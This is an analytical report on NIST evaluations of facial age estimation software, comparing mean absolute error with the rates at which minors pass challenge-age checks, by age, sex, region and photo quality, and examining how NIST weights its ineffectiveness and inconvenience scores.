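The two algorithms' rates differ by more than nine percentage points, which is far too much to be chance. Even if the test had included only 1,000 boys, the standard error of unissey-001's rate would be about one point.

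Rounding could explain part of it, however. Unissey's algorithm returns whole years, so if it rounds to the nearest year, an estimate of 24.6 becomes 25 and the person passes. Unissey's separate yes-or-no function provides a check because it passes only people with an estimate above 25, which in whole years means 26 or more. On this stricter test, the FPR falls to 6.1% for boys and 7.4% for girls. That is still more than four times roc-001's rate for boys and three times cyberlink-001's rate for girls, although both of those algorithms were tested at the easier threshold of 25. The algorithms in the Border comparisons all return fractions of a year, so rounding can't be the cause there.

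On the Border photographs of boys, yoti-002's MAE is 1.4 years lower than roc-001's, but its FPR is more than double roc-001's. This reversal is clearer than one between two algorithms with nearly equal MAEs.

Even among the most accurate algorithms, two with the same MAE can have different FPRs. On the Application photographs of boys, idemia-002 and yoti-001 both have an MAE of 1.7 years. Their FPRs are both low, but yoti-001's is six times idemia-002's (1.2% versus 0.2%).

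MAE can mislead even when the same algorithm is tested on two kinds of photograph. For girls, cyberlink-000 has a lower MAE on the Border webcam photographs than on the Application photographs (4.2 years against 5.2), but a higher FPR (10.6% against 9.1%). For boys, innovatrics-000 has an MAE of 2.5 years on both sets, but its FPR is 0.7% on the Application photographs and 1.7% on the Border ones. The two sets may contain different mixes of people, so picture quality may not be the only reason for these differences.

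### Steady overestimates and rare large ones

A comparison of roc-001 with cvut-001, from the Czech Technical University in Prague, suggests one reason an algorithm with larger average errors might admit fewer minors. For 14- to 17-year-olds, roc-001 has the higher MAE but the lower FPR for both boys and girls, on both Application and Border photographs. For the visa photographs, Hanaoka and colleagues also publish the mean error, which shows how the two algorithms differ.

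| Visa photographs, all ages (years) | roc-001 | cvut-001 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MAE | 4.55 | 4.18 |
| Median absolute error | 4.27 | 3.00 |
| Mean error (bias) | +4.00 | +0.01 |
| Standard deviation of absolute errors | 2.88 | 5.08 |
| Spread of signed errors (calculated) | 3.6 | 6.6 |

The last row follows from the MAE, the standard deviation and the bias. On these photographs, roc-001 tends to estimate ages about four years too high, and its errors vary relatively little around that. Overestimates account for about 94% of its total error. cvut-001 has almost no bias, and half of its errors are three years or less, but some are large enough to pull the average error above four years.

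Overestimating every age by four years adds four years to the MAE, but a 16-year-old is then estimated to be only 20 and still faces a further check. An algorithm with no bias but a wide spread will estimate some 16-year-olds to be 25, which lets them avoid that check.

The bias in roc-001 still matters for a 17-year-old, because it accounts for half of the eight years between the true age and the challenge age. If the errors on the visa photographs were normally distributed, roc-001 would overestimate by at least eight years 13% of the time, and cvut-001 11% of the time. Only for minors who need a larger overestimate would roc-001 do better. For a 14-year-old, who needs eleven years, the rates would be 2.6% for roc-001 and 4.7% for cvut-001.

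The visa photographs come from applicants of all ages in Mexico, while the comparison of MAE and FPR uses photographs of teenagers from around the world. An algorithm's bias and spread may well differ between the two sets, so the visa results suggest a cause but don't prove it.

The photographs of teenagers provide some support for this explanation. When the challenge age rises from 25 to 28, the FPR of roc-001 for girls on Application photographs drops from 4.0% to 0.6%, a factor of almost seven. The FPR of cvut-001 drops from 10.0% to 2.5%, a factor of four. We would expect a smaller drop for cvut-001 if it made more of the very large overestimates, since raising the challenge age by three years does less to stop those.

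On the Border photographs of boys, yoti-002 had an FPR of 6.7% and an MAE of 2.7 years. Anyone under 18 must be overestimated by more than seven years to pass a check set at 25. If the errors followed a single normal curve, that FPR would require an MAE of at least 3.1 years, whatever the bias. Large overestimates must therefore be more common than a normal curve with an MAE of 2.7 years allows. A plausible cause is that the photographs mix groups with different errors, and badly lit pictures could form one such group.

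### Where MAE does help

The two measures usually agree on which of two algorithms is better. On the Border photographs of boys, the five algorithms with the lowest MAE also have the five lowest FPRs. On the Application photographs of girls, the same four algorithms have the lowest values on both measures, and the same three have the highest. The algorithm hzailu-001 has an MAE of 6.9 years for both sexes on the Application photographs and admits more than a third of the minors, so a buyer could safely reject it on its MAE alone.

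The 33 algorithms form 528 pairs. On the Application photographs of boys, the algorithm with the lower MAE has the higher FPR in 73 of those pairs, or 14%. For girls, the number is 94, or 18%. Some of these differences are as small as 0.1 percentage points and might disappear in a new test.

Choosing by lower MAE is therefore much better than choosing at random, provided that the MAE is for minors, and it is a reasonable way to make a shortlist. The buyer still needs the FPR to choose from the shortlist. The regulator needs it to know what proportion of minors get through, because even a perfect ranking would not give that rate.

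### Averages for young adults

The first MAE in the NIST report is for adults aged 18 to 24, who appear in all four sets of photographs. This MAE is a poorer guide to the FPR, as the results for four algorithms on the Application photographs show.

| Algorithm | MAE, ages 18–24 | MAE, boys 14–17 | FPR, boys | MAE, girls 14–17 | FPR, girls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| roc-001 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 1.3% | 4.4 | 4.0% |
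| cvut-001 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 3.9% | 3.7 | 10.0% |
| neurotechnology-001 | 3.2 | 5.6 | 15.7% | 4.9 | 12.5% |
| yoti-001 | 4.1 | 1.7 | 1.2% | 3.4 | 9.0% |

The first three algorithms are equally accurate on young adults, but neurotechnology-001 admits twelve times as many boys as roc-001. The MAE of neurotechnology-001 for boys is 5.6 years, so the problem would have been visible in an MAE calculated for the right ages. Yoti-001 has the highest MAE of the four on young adults but the lowest FPR for boys.

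An MAE from mugshots, such as the one in ROC's announcement, has the same weakness. The mugshots include nobody under 17, so they can't show how an algorithm treats a 15-year-old.

### Results from 2026

NIST has continued to add algorithms, and the leaders change quickly. In the May 2026 update, a new algorithm from the German company Dermalog had the lowest FPR at a challenge age of 25, at 1.7% plus or minus one percentage point, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. In August 2025, Dermalog's latest entry had admitted 16.7% of girls aged 14 to 17 on the Application photographs, the fourth-highest rate of the 33 algorithms. The two percentages may not be comparable. Several algorithms already had rates below 1.7% for 14- to 17-year-olds in 2025, so the new figure probably refers to a harder group, such as 17-year-olds alone.

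The two measures still rank algorithms differently in the newer results. Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark Shufti makes debut* reports that in a February 2026 update, a new ROC algorithm had one of the ten lowest MAEs for most demographic groups, but its FPR ranked only 15th for ages 8 to 12 and 25th for ages 17 to 22. Both age groups fall outside the 13-to-16 range in NIST's test for children's online safety, where the aim can be to keep out older people as well as younger ones, for example from a chat room for teenagers.

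In *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case* (September 2026), Singal reported that the rankings also change with image resolution, demographic group, threshold and the weight given to each age. NIST now publishes a report card for each algorithm that lists the MAE and the FPR in one table, so a buyer can check both.

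## How NIST reports error rates at each age and challenge age

With a challenge age of 25, roc-001 admits 4.0% of girls aged 14 to 17 on the Application photographs, and about 10% of girls aged 17. The combined figure is lower because it includes younger girls, who pass less often. Hanaoka and colleagues therefore also publish the false positive rate (FPR) for each year of age, and break it down by challenge age, sex, region of birth and type of photograph. The figures below come from their August 2025 edition, which covers 33 algorithms, unless another date is given.

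### One year of age at a time

The table shows how often seven of the algorithms estimate a person's age as 25 or older on the Application photographs. Each rate is an average over twelve groups, one for each sex in each of six regions of birth, and every group counts equally.

| Algorithm | Age 14 | Age 15 | Age 16 | Age 17 | Age 18 | Age 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| idemia-002 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.8% | 1.9% | 3.0% | 10.2% |
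| regula-000 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 4.0% | 12.0% |
| roc-001 | 0.4% | 1.7% | 3.1% | 6.8% | 10.4% | 27.7% |
| roc-000 | 2.0% | 3.7% | 6.3% | 10.3% | 13.8% | 29.5% |
| neurotechnology-000 | 20.0% | 23.1% | 29.3% | 35.3% | 38.0% | 46.5% |
| viante-000 | 9.1% | 14.8% | 26.0% | 37.3% | 45.2% | 69.0% |
| hzailu-001 | 24.6% | 33.6% | 44.4% | 52.2% | 59.0% | 71.7% |

All 33 algorithms admit 17-year-olds at a higher rate than 14-year-olds, as we would expect, since older teenagers need a smaller overestimate to pass. The rate rises from 0.1% to 2.4% for regula-000 and from 2.0% to 10.3% for roc-000. For neurotechnology-000 it less than doubles, which suggests that this algorithm makes very large overestimates almost as often as large ones.

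At age 17, none of the 33 algorithms has an FPR below 1%, eight are below 5%, and another ten are between 5% and 10%.

The meaning of the columns for 18 and 20 depends on the legal age. If it is 18, 18-year-olds should pass, but idemia-002 passes only 3.0% of them, so its false negative rate (FNR) at that age is 97%. It rejects so many because their faces look much like those of the 17-year-olds it must stop. If the legal age is 21, as for alcohol in most of the United States, 20-year-olds are under age, and even idemia-002 admits one in ten of them at this challenge age.

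An FPR for several ages together is the average of the separate rates, weighted by how many people of each age are in the test. If $s_x$ is the share of the tested minors who are $x$ years old, then

$$\text{FPR}_{14\text{–}17} = \sum_{x=14}^{17} s_x\,\text{FPR}(x)$$

With equal numbers of minors at each age, roc-000 would have a pooled FPR of 5.6%. If 70% of the minors were 17 and the other three ages made up 10% each, it would be 8.4%. If 70% were 14 instead, it would be 3.4%. A company could therefore more than halve its published error rate by testing mostly 14-year-olds rather than mostly 17-year-olds.

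The mix of ages in a test can also change how two products compare. A test of 14-year-olds would make viante-000 look more than twice as good as neurotechnology-000, but at age 17 the two are about equal.

Hanaoka and colleagues warn that their own pooled figures for ages 14 to 17 have this weakness, because the number of boys and girls at each age depends on who happened to visit an immigration office. They recommend testing a working system on boys and girls of each age in realistic proportions. Their score, "ineffectiveness", gives more weight to older teenagers. A regulator can avoid the problem by asking for the rate at 17 on its own.

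### Raising the challenge age to 28

NIST gives the same table for a challenge age of 28. Every algorithm necessarily admits fewer minors at 28 than at 25, but the size of the drop varies a lot between algorithms.

| Algorithm | FPR at age 17, T = 25 | FPR at age 17, T = 28 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| regula-000 | 2.4% | 0.5% |
| innovatrics-001 | 4.8% | 0.9% |
| yoti-001 | 11.0% | 4.0% |
| neurotechnology-001 | 16.9% | 2.7% |
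| inbut-000 | 20.0% | 9.5% |
| hzailu-001 | 52.2% | 26.3% |

Raising the challenge age from 25 to 28 cuts the error rate for 17-year-olds by a factor of almost five for regula-000 and six for neurotechnology-001, but only halves it for inbut-000, from Brno University of Technology. About half of the 17-year-olds whom inbut-000 estimates at 25 or older are also estimated at 28 or older, so they pass at either challenge age.

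At a challenge age of 25, yoti-001 is clearly better than neurotechnology-001, but neurotechnology-001 has the lower error rate at 28. A ranking at one challenge age therefore may not hold at another. Singal reported that the order of the algorithms still depended on the threshold in September 2026.

Keeping the same buffer between the legal age and the challenge age gives similar error rates at different legal ages for some algorithms but not for others. Under this rule, if Challenge 25 works for a legal age of 18, Challenge 28 should work about as well for 21. Hanaoka and colleagues describe this as a rough rule and prefer measurements. The rule holds well for roc-000, which admits 10.3% of 17-year-olds at Challenge 25 and 10.0% of 20-year-olds at Challenge 28. For neurotechnology-001 the two rates are 16.9% and 6.5%, so the rule would greatly overstate the share of 20-year-olds admitted.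 For idemia-002 they are 1.9% and 3.3%, so the rule would understate it.

### Working backwards from a target

A regulator may prefer to set the acceptable FPR first and then find the challenge age that meets it. Hanaoka and colleagues also list, for each algorithm and each age from 15 to 20, the challenge age that brings the FPR below 10%, 5% or 1%. Here is the range across the 33 algorithms for 17-year-olds on the Application photographs.

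| Target FPR at age 17 | Lowest challenge age | Median | Highest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 22 | 25 | 31 |
| 5% | 23 | 26 | 32 |
| 1% | 26 | 30 | 36 |

The two best algorithms on this measure are idemia-002 and regula-000, which need challenge ages of 22, 23 and 26. The worst is hzailu-001. No algorithm could keep the FPR for 17-year-olds below 1% at the usual challenge age of 25, and a typical one needed a challenge age of 30.

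Results in this form show how much a stricter target raises the challenge age. For the median algorithm, tightening the target from 10% to 5% adds one year, and tightening it from 5% to 1% adds another four. Each added year sends more people in their twenties to a further check. Results in this form also let an operator with a better algorithm use a lower challenge age, which a fixed "Challenge 25" rule would not. With idemia-002, an operator could meet a 5% target with a five-year buffer.

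The same list helps with other age limits. If a service is restricted to people aged 16 and over, 15-year-olds are the hardest cases, and the challenge age that achieves a 1% error rate for them ranges from 23 to 35.

These challenge ages don't quite agree with the rates by year of age. At a challenge age of 25, cvut-002 admits 6.4% of 17-year-olds when all twelve groups count equally, yet the list of targets gives 25 as high enough to bring the rate below 5%. This is probably because the list pools all the photographs, which gives larger groups more weight. People born in East Asia are the largest group, and cvut-002 admits few of them. A country with a different population might need a higher challenge age than the one listed.

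### Sex and region of birth

Hanaoka and colleagues use region of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity when they examine which 17-year-olds pass. They group people born in 34 countries into East Africa, West Africa, Eastern Europe, East Asia, South East Asia and South Asia. They leave out countries with a lot of immigration from other continents, such as the United Kingdom, France and the United States, because birth there is a poor indicator of ethnicity. They also do not estimate skin tone from the photographs, because lighting and camera settings make it unreliable.

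The table gives the lowest and highest rates among the twelve groups for each of five algorithms, using Application photographs of 17-year-olds and a challenge age of 25.

| Algorithm | Average | Lowest group | Highest group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| regula-000 | 2.4% | Boys, Eastern Europe: 0% | Girls, West Africa: 9% ± 3 |
| innovatrics-001 | 4.8% | Boys, Eastern Europe: 0% | Girls, West Africa: 22% ± 4 |
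| dermalog-001 | 13.4% | Boys, Eastern Europe: 4% ± 2 | Girls, Eastern Europe: 31% ± 5 |
| neurotechnology-001 | 16.9% | Boys, Eastern Europe: 6% ± 2 | Boys, East Asia: 37% ± 2 |
| neurotechnology-000 | 35.3% | Boys, Eastern Europe: 6% ± 2 | Boys, West Africa: 84% ± 4 |

The averages don't show most of this variation. cyberlink-001 and innovatrics-001 have almost the same average, 4.7% and 4.8%. But cyberlink-001 admits 12% of girls born in West Africa and 3.4% of girls born in East Asia, while innovatrics-001 admits 22% and 1.4%. Which of the two admits fewer minors therefore depends on who lives in the country that uses it.

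Girls usually pass more often than boys. With regula-000, they do so in all six regions; in East Africa, the rates are 7% for girls and 0.3% for boys. One exception is the algorithm from the Irish company Daon, which admits 19% of boys born in South Asia and 9% of girls born there. Boys born in Eastern Europe have the lowest rate with most algorithms, but no group has the highest rate with all of them.

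Hanaoka and colleagues expect such patterns to differ between algorithms, because developers train on their own photographs and software tends to do worse on groups that are rare in its training data. The two algorithms from Neurotechnology fit this explanation. Between the October 2023 and July 2024 versions, the rate for boys born in West Africa fell from 84% to 10%, while the rate for boys born in East Asia went from 36% to 37%. The average halved, so a buyer who looked only at that figure might have assumed that results had improved for everyone.

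To summarise the differences in one number, NIST uses the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income. For $M$ groups with rates $x_1, \dots, x_M$ and average rate $\mu$, it is

$$G = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} |x_i - x_j|}{2M(M-1)\mu}$$

The Gini coefficient is 0 if the software admits every group at the same rate and 1 if it admits people from only one group. It measures only how equal the rates are, so an algorithm that admits many minors can still score well. At age 17, hzailu-001 has the lowest coefficient of the 33 algorithms, 0.13, because it admits at least a third of every group. The coefficient for idemia-002 is 0.55, although its highest rate in any group is only 7%. A regulator concerned about fairness would learn more from the highest rate in any group than from the Gini coefficient.

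The ranges after the ± signs show how much chance could have affected each rate. NIST estimates them by bootstrapping. It draws a new random sample from the same photographs 1,000 times, calculates the FPR each time, and reports the range that covers the middle 95% of the results. The groups are fairly small. At age 17, they range from 316 photographs of boys born in West Africa to 1,563 of boys born in East Asia.

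This method fails when nobody in the group passes. Every new sample also contains no passes, so the published result is "0.000 ± 0.000", which looks like certainty. With 316 photographs and no passes, the true rate could still be almost 1%.

### Poorer photographs

Most algorithms admit more minors when tested on the Border photographs, which come from webcams, than on the Application photographs. The table covers ages 14 to 17 at a challenge age of 25.

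| Algorithm | Girls, Application | Girls, Border | Boys, Application | Boys, Border |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| idemia-001 | 1.2% | 1.5% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| cognitec-000 | 1.4% | 5.0% | 0.5% | 5.1% |
| incode-000 | 3.3% | 17.7% | 0.6% | 6.5% |
| yoti-003 | 5.6% | 19.7% | 0.8% | 7.7% |
| jumio-000 | 8.8% | 42.9% | 2.1% | 22.9% |
| viante-000 | 25.3% | 21.6% | 13.8% | 11.3% |

Incode-000 admits one girl in thirty on the good photographs and more than one in six on the Border photographs, which were taken by webcam. The rate is higher on the Border photographs for boys with 28 of the 33 algorithms, and for girls with 26. But idemia-001 is only slightly less accurate on them, so poor photographs don't always make an age check much less accurate.

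Angle, lighting, resolution and glasses all differ between the two sets, and Hanaoka and colleagues have not worked out how much each contributes. They did compare Border photographs of people with and without glasses, which matters for a website because anyone can put on a pair. Four of the six algorithms in the original test made larger errors when people wore glasses.

In January 2026, NIST added a ranking of algorithms by mean absolute error (MAE) at different distances between the pupils, measured in pixels, according to Biometric Update's *Latest NIST FATE sees two new algorithms, fresh focus on interocular distance*. A small distance means lower image quality, because the face takes up few pixels. The ranking uses mugshots, so it leaves out younger teenagers. NIST's report cards for individual algorithms are more useful here because they plot the FPR of 16-year-olds against the challenge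 age for each set of photographs. A regulator can use them to find the rate at any threshold and see how far it rises with worse pictures.

An operator can partly control image quality by refusing dark or blurred selfies. A buyer who chose software based on its Application results should therefore check that the live system refuses such images.

### Software that answers only yes or no

A developer could train software to decide whether someone is old enough, rather than to estimate their exact age, and penalise most heavily the errors that let minors in. To allow for this, NIST's test lets each developer supply a second function that takes a photograph and an age limit and returns only true or false.

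For most algorithms, a dedicated classifier and an age estimate with a threshold have FPRs that are identical or differ by 0.1 percentage points. Hanaoka and colleagues conclude that they have no evidence "(yet)" that the classifier can do better.

That is weak evidence against the idea, because hardly anyone seems to have tried it. For five developers, the second function just called the first and compared the result with the limit, so the rates had to match. Three algorithms, unissey-001, hzailu-001 and viante-000, do have a lower FPR with the yes-or-no function. All three estimate ages in whole years. Unissey's function rejects an estimate of exactly 25, and the other two probably do as well. For viante-000, using the yes-or-no function lowers the FPR for girls from 25.3% to 16.3%. A contract or regulation should therefore say whether an estimate of exactly 25 passes.

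### Spaces meant for teenagers

A chat room for teenagers has to keep out adults as well as younger children. NIST covers this case with a separate group of measures called "child online safety", built around the ages 13 to 16. A person gets in if the estimated age falls within that band:

$$13 \le \hat a < 17$$

The true positive rate is presumably the share of 13- to 16-year-olds whom the software estimates at 13 to 16. One false positive rate covers ages 8 to 12, and another covers ages 17 to 22. The second is the share of 17- to 22-year-olds whom the software estimates at 13 to 16, according to a caption from NIST's results reproduced in ROC (2024). NIST also reports an MAE for ages 13 to 16, which companies like to advertise.

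In October 2024 a new algorithm from Yoti had the lowest MAE for these ages, 1.88 years, according to Biometric Update's *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans*. Its true positive rate was 57%, so it would have turned away more than four in ten of the teenagers the chat room was meant for. A rate near this is expected because the band is only four years wide. If errors are normal and unbiased with an MAE of 1.88 years, about 55% of people spread evenly across the band will get an estimate inside it. The algorithm's FPR for 8- to 12-year-olds was 8.3%, the third-best result at the time.

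A 19-year-old gets into the chat room only if the software estimates their age as at least two years too low, so software that tends to overestimate ages is good at keeping adults out. This may be why ROC came second for ages 17 to 22 in late 2024, shortly after submitting roc-001, which overestimates ages by four years on average on the visa photographs. In March 2026, ROC announced that its next algorithm, roc-002, had the lowest MAE of all for ages 13 to 16. For ages 17 to 22, its newest algorithm ranked only 25th in the February 2026 update. There were more competitors by then, but a company can evidently rise to the top on one of these measures while falling far down on another.

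The true positive rate is useful only alongside the two FPRs. Bynn Intelligence (2026) announced in July that its algorithm ranked first on true positive rate for ages 13 to 16. Software that estimated everyone at 15 would score 100% on this measure, but it would also admit every 8-year-old and every 22-year-old.

The FPR for ages 8 to 12 may also mislead a regulator enforcing a minimum age of 13 on an ordinary social network. If it counts only estimates from 13 to 16, as the measure for older people does, it omits a 12-year-old whom the software takes for 18. That child could join the social network, though not the teenagers' chat room. The rate for a minimum age of 13 alone would therefore be at least as high as the published one.

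Average errors are smaller for younger children. On the visa photographs, the most accurate algorithm misses the age of babies under one by about four months on average, compared with 3.5 years for people aged 30. A single MAE for everyone under 18 would therefore be lower than the MAE for teenagers alone.

### Which ages the rankings cover

NIST's online rankings change with each update, and news reports often repeat a figure without its age range. These are the age ranges for the main measures.

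| Measure | Ages covered | What it counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General MAE | 18 to 30 | Average error in years |
| Challenge 25 FPR | 17 | Estimates of 25 or more |
| Child online safety MAE | 13 to 16 | Average error in years |
| Child online safety FPR, younger | 8 to 12 | Probably estimates from 13 to 16 |
| Child online safety FPR, older | 17 to 22 | Estimates from 13 to 16 |

The first row is from a caption on the website of Innovatrics, a Slovak developer. According to the caption, the general MAE is an average over both sexes and each age from 18 to 30, so it includes no minors.

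According to ROC's 2024 page, the Challenge 25 ranking on Border photographs is for 17-year-olds, and the published figures show that the ranking on Application photographs is too. Biometric Update's *Biometric age estimation graduates with high marks from NIST, ACCS* gave rates from 4.7% for Incode to 35.3% for Neurotechnology in May 2024. These are identical to the rates for 17-year-olds in NIST's breakdown by year of age, so they can be compared with later results.

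| Results from | Lowest Challenge 25 FPR at age 17 | Developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 2024 | 4.7% ± 1.7 | Incode |
| Later in 2024 | 2.4% ± 1.1 | Idemia |
| August 2025 | 1.9% | Idemia |
| May 2026 | 1.7% ± 1.0 | Dermalog |

The 2.4% comes from Biometric Update's *Age estimation leaders emerge in NIST evaluation*, and the 1.7% from its report on the May 2026 update. The 1.7% almost certainly also refers to 17-year-olds, probably in the Application photographs. If so, Dermalog has improved greatly, because its previous algorithm admitted 15.2% of the same group.

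It is less clear whether Dermalog has really overtaken Idemia, since the gap is only 0.2 percentage points. The published ranges exaggerate the uncertainty. The ± 1.1 given for Idemia's 2.4% matches the average of the ranges for the twelve separate groups. Chance errors in different groups partly cancel out, so the range for the overall average should be nearer ± 0.4, which is still larger than the gap.

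In the July 2025 update, different companies had the lowest average error and the lowest rate of admitting minors. Yoti had the lowest MAE for ages 13 to 16, and Idemia had the lowest Challenge 25 FPR on both sets of photographs, according to Biometric Update's *Latest NIST age estimation test shows gains by Cognitec, Idemia, Innovatrics, Yoti*. Yoti's newest algorithm at the time, yoti-003, admitted 6.7% of 17-year-olds on the Application photographs, three and a half times Idemia's rate.

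The May 2026 update also included an algorithm from Onfido, which belongs to the security company Entrust. Its FNR was 6.0% for women, the lowest so far, and 12.8% for men. Biometric Update gives no age range for these figures. They can't be for people who have just turned 18, because a good Challenge 25 system stops nearly all of them. They may be for 25-year-olds, since NIST's report cards plot the FNR at that age.

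### What archived photographs leave out

Outside the visa set, NIST's main collections include nobody under 14. Results for children aged 13 and under therefore come from people who applied for US visas in Mexico, and some of their pictures are photographs of paper prints. A country that sets its age limit at 13 has no NIST results for children near that age who were born in Africa, Asia or Europe. The breakdown by region also omits Western Europe and the Americas.

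The people in these photographs were applying for immigration papers or crossing a border, and had no reason to look older than they were, unlike a 16-year-old who wants to get into an adult website. Hanaoka and colleagues also left out disguises and deliberate attacks, such as holding up a picture of an adult, so their FPR is the rate for minors who show their own faces and don't try to cheat.

NIST's test does not include live sessions, so the rate in a real app could be higher or lower. An app that asks for better light or a straighter pose should get fewer of the bad pictures that raise the FPR on the Border photographs. But a teenager who fails may be able to try again, and some will pass on a later attempt. NIST measures how much estimates vary within 30-second videos of 482 people who sit almost still. It reports the result as an average deviation in years, which, like the MAE, does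 not give the chance that at least one of several selfies will produce an estimate of 25.

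## From an error rate to the number of minors admitted

At a challenge age of 25, regula-000 admits 2.4% of 17-year-olds in NIST's Application photographs. At that rate, if 1,000 people aged 17 try to enter a website, about 24 will pass, and if 100,000 try, about 2,400 will. To work out how many minors get in, a regulator needs to know how many try at each age and the false positive rate (FPR) for that age.

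### Weighting each age by how many people try

Hanaoka and colleagues combine these quantities in a score they call ineffectiveness. For a legal age $L$ and a challenge age $T$, it is

$$\text{Ineffectiveness}(T) = \frac{\sum_{i=0}^{L-1} w_i\,p_i\,\text{FPR}_i(T)}{\sum_{i=0}^{L-1} w_i\,p_i}$$

Here $w_i$ is the share of the population aged $i$, and $p_i$ is the chance that a person of that age tries to get past the check. Their product is the relative number of people of each age who try, so ineffectiveness is the FPR among the minors who try.

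An analyst can take the population shares from a census. The chance of trying is much harder to find, so Hanaoka and colleagues assume a value for it. In their example, 60% of 17-year-olds would try to get into a service for adults, but only 1.1% of 13-year-olds would. These two figures fit the formula

$$p_i = 0.6 \times e^{\,i-17}$$

in which the chance falls by a factor of about 2.7 for each year below 17. It is 22% at age 16, 8% at 15 and 3% at 14.

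Hanaoka and colleagues call this model "ad hoc and certainly imprecise in real operations". They think 60% may be too pessimistic for many societies, and they expect local analysts to adapt or replace the model. They also suggest using separate chances for boys and girls. For ages 14 to 17, yoti-001 admits 1.2% of boys and 9.0% of girls, so its combined FPR is about 5% if boys and girls try equally often, but about 3% if boys make three-quarters of the attempts.

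The 60% itself has no effect on the score, because it multiplies both the top and the bottom of the fraction and cancels out. It does affect the number of minors admitted. Suppose a city has 10,000 people of each age from 14 to 17, and they try as often as the model assumes. With regula-000 and a challenge age of 25, the results are:

| Age | People who try | FPR | Minors who pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
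| 14 | 299 | 0.1% | 0.3 |
| 15 | 812 | 0.4% | 3 |
| 16 | 2,207 | 1.2% | 26 |
| 17 | 6,000 | 2.4% | 144 |
| All | 9,318 | 1.9% | 174 |

If everyone were half as likely to try, 87 minors would pass instead of 174, but the ineffectiveness would still be 1.9%. The Application photographs include no 13-year-olds, but only 110 children of that age would try, so leaving them out hardly changes the total.

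### NIST's published scores use the opposite weights

NIST's published ineffectiveness for regula-000 at this challenge age is 0.3%, not 1.9%. The difference seems to come from a reversed sign in the report's formula for $p_i$, which makes a 13-year-old about 55 times as likely to try as a 17-year-old, although the surrounding text describes the opposite.

With equal numbers of people at each age from 14 to 17, the printed formula puts 64% of the weight on 14-year-olds and only 3% on 17-year-olds. Applying these weights to the FPR at each age gives exactly the published scores of 3.0% for roc-000, 22.0% for neurotechnology-000 and 29.3% for hzailu-001. The original edition of the report, NIST (2024), has the same mismatch.

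The table compares the published scores at a challenge age of 25 with the scores that follow from the weights described in the text.

| Algorithm | Published | With the weights described |
| --- | --- | --- |
| regula-000 | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| roc-000 | 3.0% | 8.5% |
| cvut-001 | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| unissey-001 | 6.7% | 16.2% |
| viante-000 | 12.8% | 31.8% |
| neurotechnology-000 | 22.0% | 32.3% |

If older teenagers are much more likely than younger ones to try to get past the check, as Hanaoka and colleagues assume, the published scores are far too low and make viante-000 look much better than neurotechnology-000, when the two are about equally bad. The scores are still valid for a service where most of the minors who try are 14, and they can show how the challenge age affects minors and adults.

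### What a higher challenge age costs adults

The matching score for adults is inconvenience, a weighted average of the false negative rate (FNR):

$$\text{Inconvenience}(T) = \frac{\sum_{i=L}^{A} w_i\,p_i\,\text{FNR}_i(T)}{\sum_{i=L}^{A} w_i\,p_i}$$

Here $A$ is the highest age in the population, and $p_i$ is the chance that an adult of age $i$ uses the service. For the published results, Hanaoka and colleagues weight every age from 18 to 71 equally.

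The table shows both published scores for three algorithms at four challenge ages. The last row is a calculation for imaginary software that always returns the exact age.

| Algorithm | Score | T = 22 | T = 25 | T = 28 | T = 31 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| regula-000 | Ineffectiveness | 2.1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| regula-000 | Inconvenience | 6.9% | 12.6% | 19.0% | 25.5% |
| roc-000 | Ineffectiveness | 13.1% | 3.0% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
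| roc-000 | Inconvenience | 4.9% | 9.9% | 15.7% | 22.1% |
| viante-000 | Ineffectiveness | 37.0% | 12.8% | 2.5% | 0.3% |
| viante-000 | Inconvenience | 0.6% | 3.6% | 10.5% | 18.8% |
| Exact software | Inconvenience | 7.4% | 13.0% | 18.5% | 24.1% |

At a challenge age of 25, even software that made no errors would stop everyone aged 18 to 24. That is seven of the 54 years of age in the calculation, or 13.0%, and regula-000's rate is already very close to that. Most of the inconvenience therefore comes from the choice of challenge age, and more accurate software would reduce it only slightly unless the operator also lowered the challenge age.

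An inconvenience well below that of exact software suggests that the software admits many minors. At a challenge age of 25, viante-000 stops only 3.6% of adults because it overestimates the ages of many people in their early twenties, as it does for many minors. To reduce its ineffectiveness to 0.3%, an operator would have to raise the challenge age to 31 and stop 18.8% of adults. An operator using regula-000 would stop 12.6% of adults at the same ineffectiveness.

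For regula-000, raising the challenge age from 22 to 25 cuts ineffectiveness by a factor of seven and stops another 5.7% of adults. Raising it from 28 to 31 stops another 6.5% of adults and does not visibly change ineffectiveness. But these scores mostly reflect 14-year-olds, whom regula-000 rarely admits. With the weights Hanaoka and colleagues describe, raising the challenge age from 25 to 28 would still cut ineffectiveness from 1.9% to 0.4%.

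The inconvenience also depends on the ages of the service's users. If a website's adult users were spread evenly over the ages 18 to 30, software that estimated age without error would stop seven in thirteen of them (54%) at a challenge age of 25.

### What share of the people who pass are minors

An investigator might examine a sample of users who have passed the check and count how many are minors. This gives a different number from the FPR, and Bayes' rule connects the two. If minors make up a share $m$ of the people who try, then

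$$P(a < L \mid \hat a \ge T) = \frac{m \times \text{FPR}}{m \times \text{FPR} + (1-m)(1-\text{FNR})}$$

Suppose 10,000 people try to enter a website that uses regula-000 with a challenge age of 25. Of these, 1,000 are 17 years old and 9,000 are adults spread evenly over ages 18 to 71. The FPR is 2.4%, so 24 minors pass. The inconvenience is 12.6%, so 87.4% of the adults, or 7,866 people, pass. Minors are 24 of the 7,890 people who pass, or 0.3%.

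Now suppose that 5,000 of the 10,000 are 17 years old.

| | 1,000 minors | 5,000 minors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minors who pass | 24 | 120 |
| Adults who pass | 7,866 | 4,370 |
| Share of minors who pass | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Minors as a share of those who pass | 0.3% | 2.7% |

The software, the challenge age and each 17-year-old's chance of getting in are the same in both columns. But five times as many minors pass in one column as in the other, and their share of the people who pass is nine times as high because there are also fewer adults.

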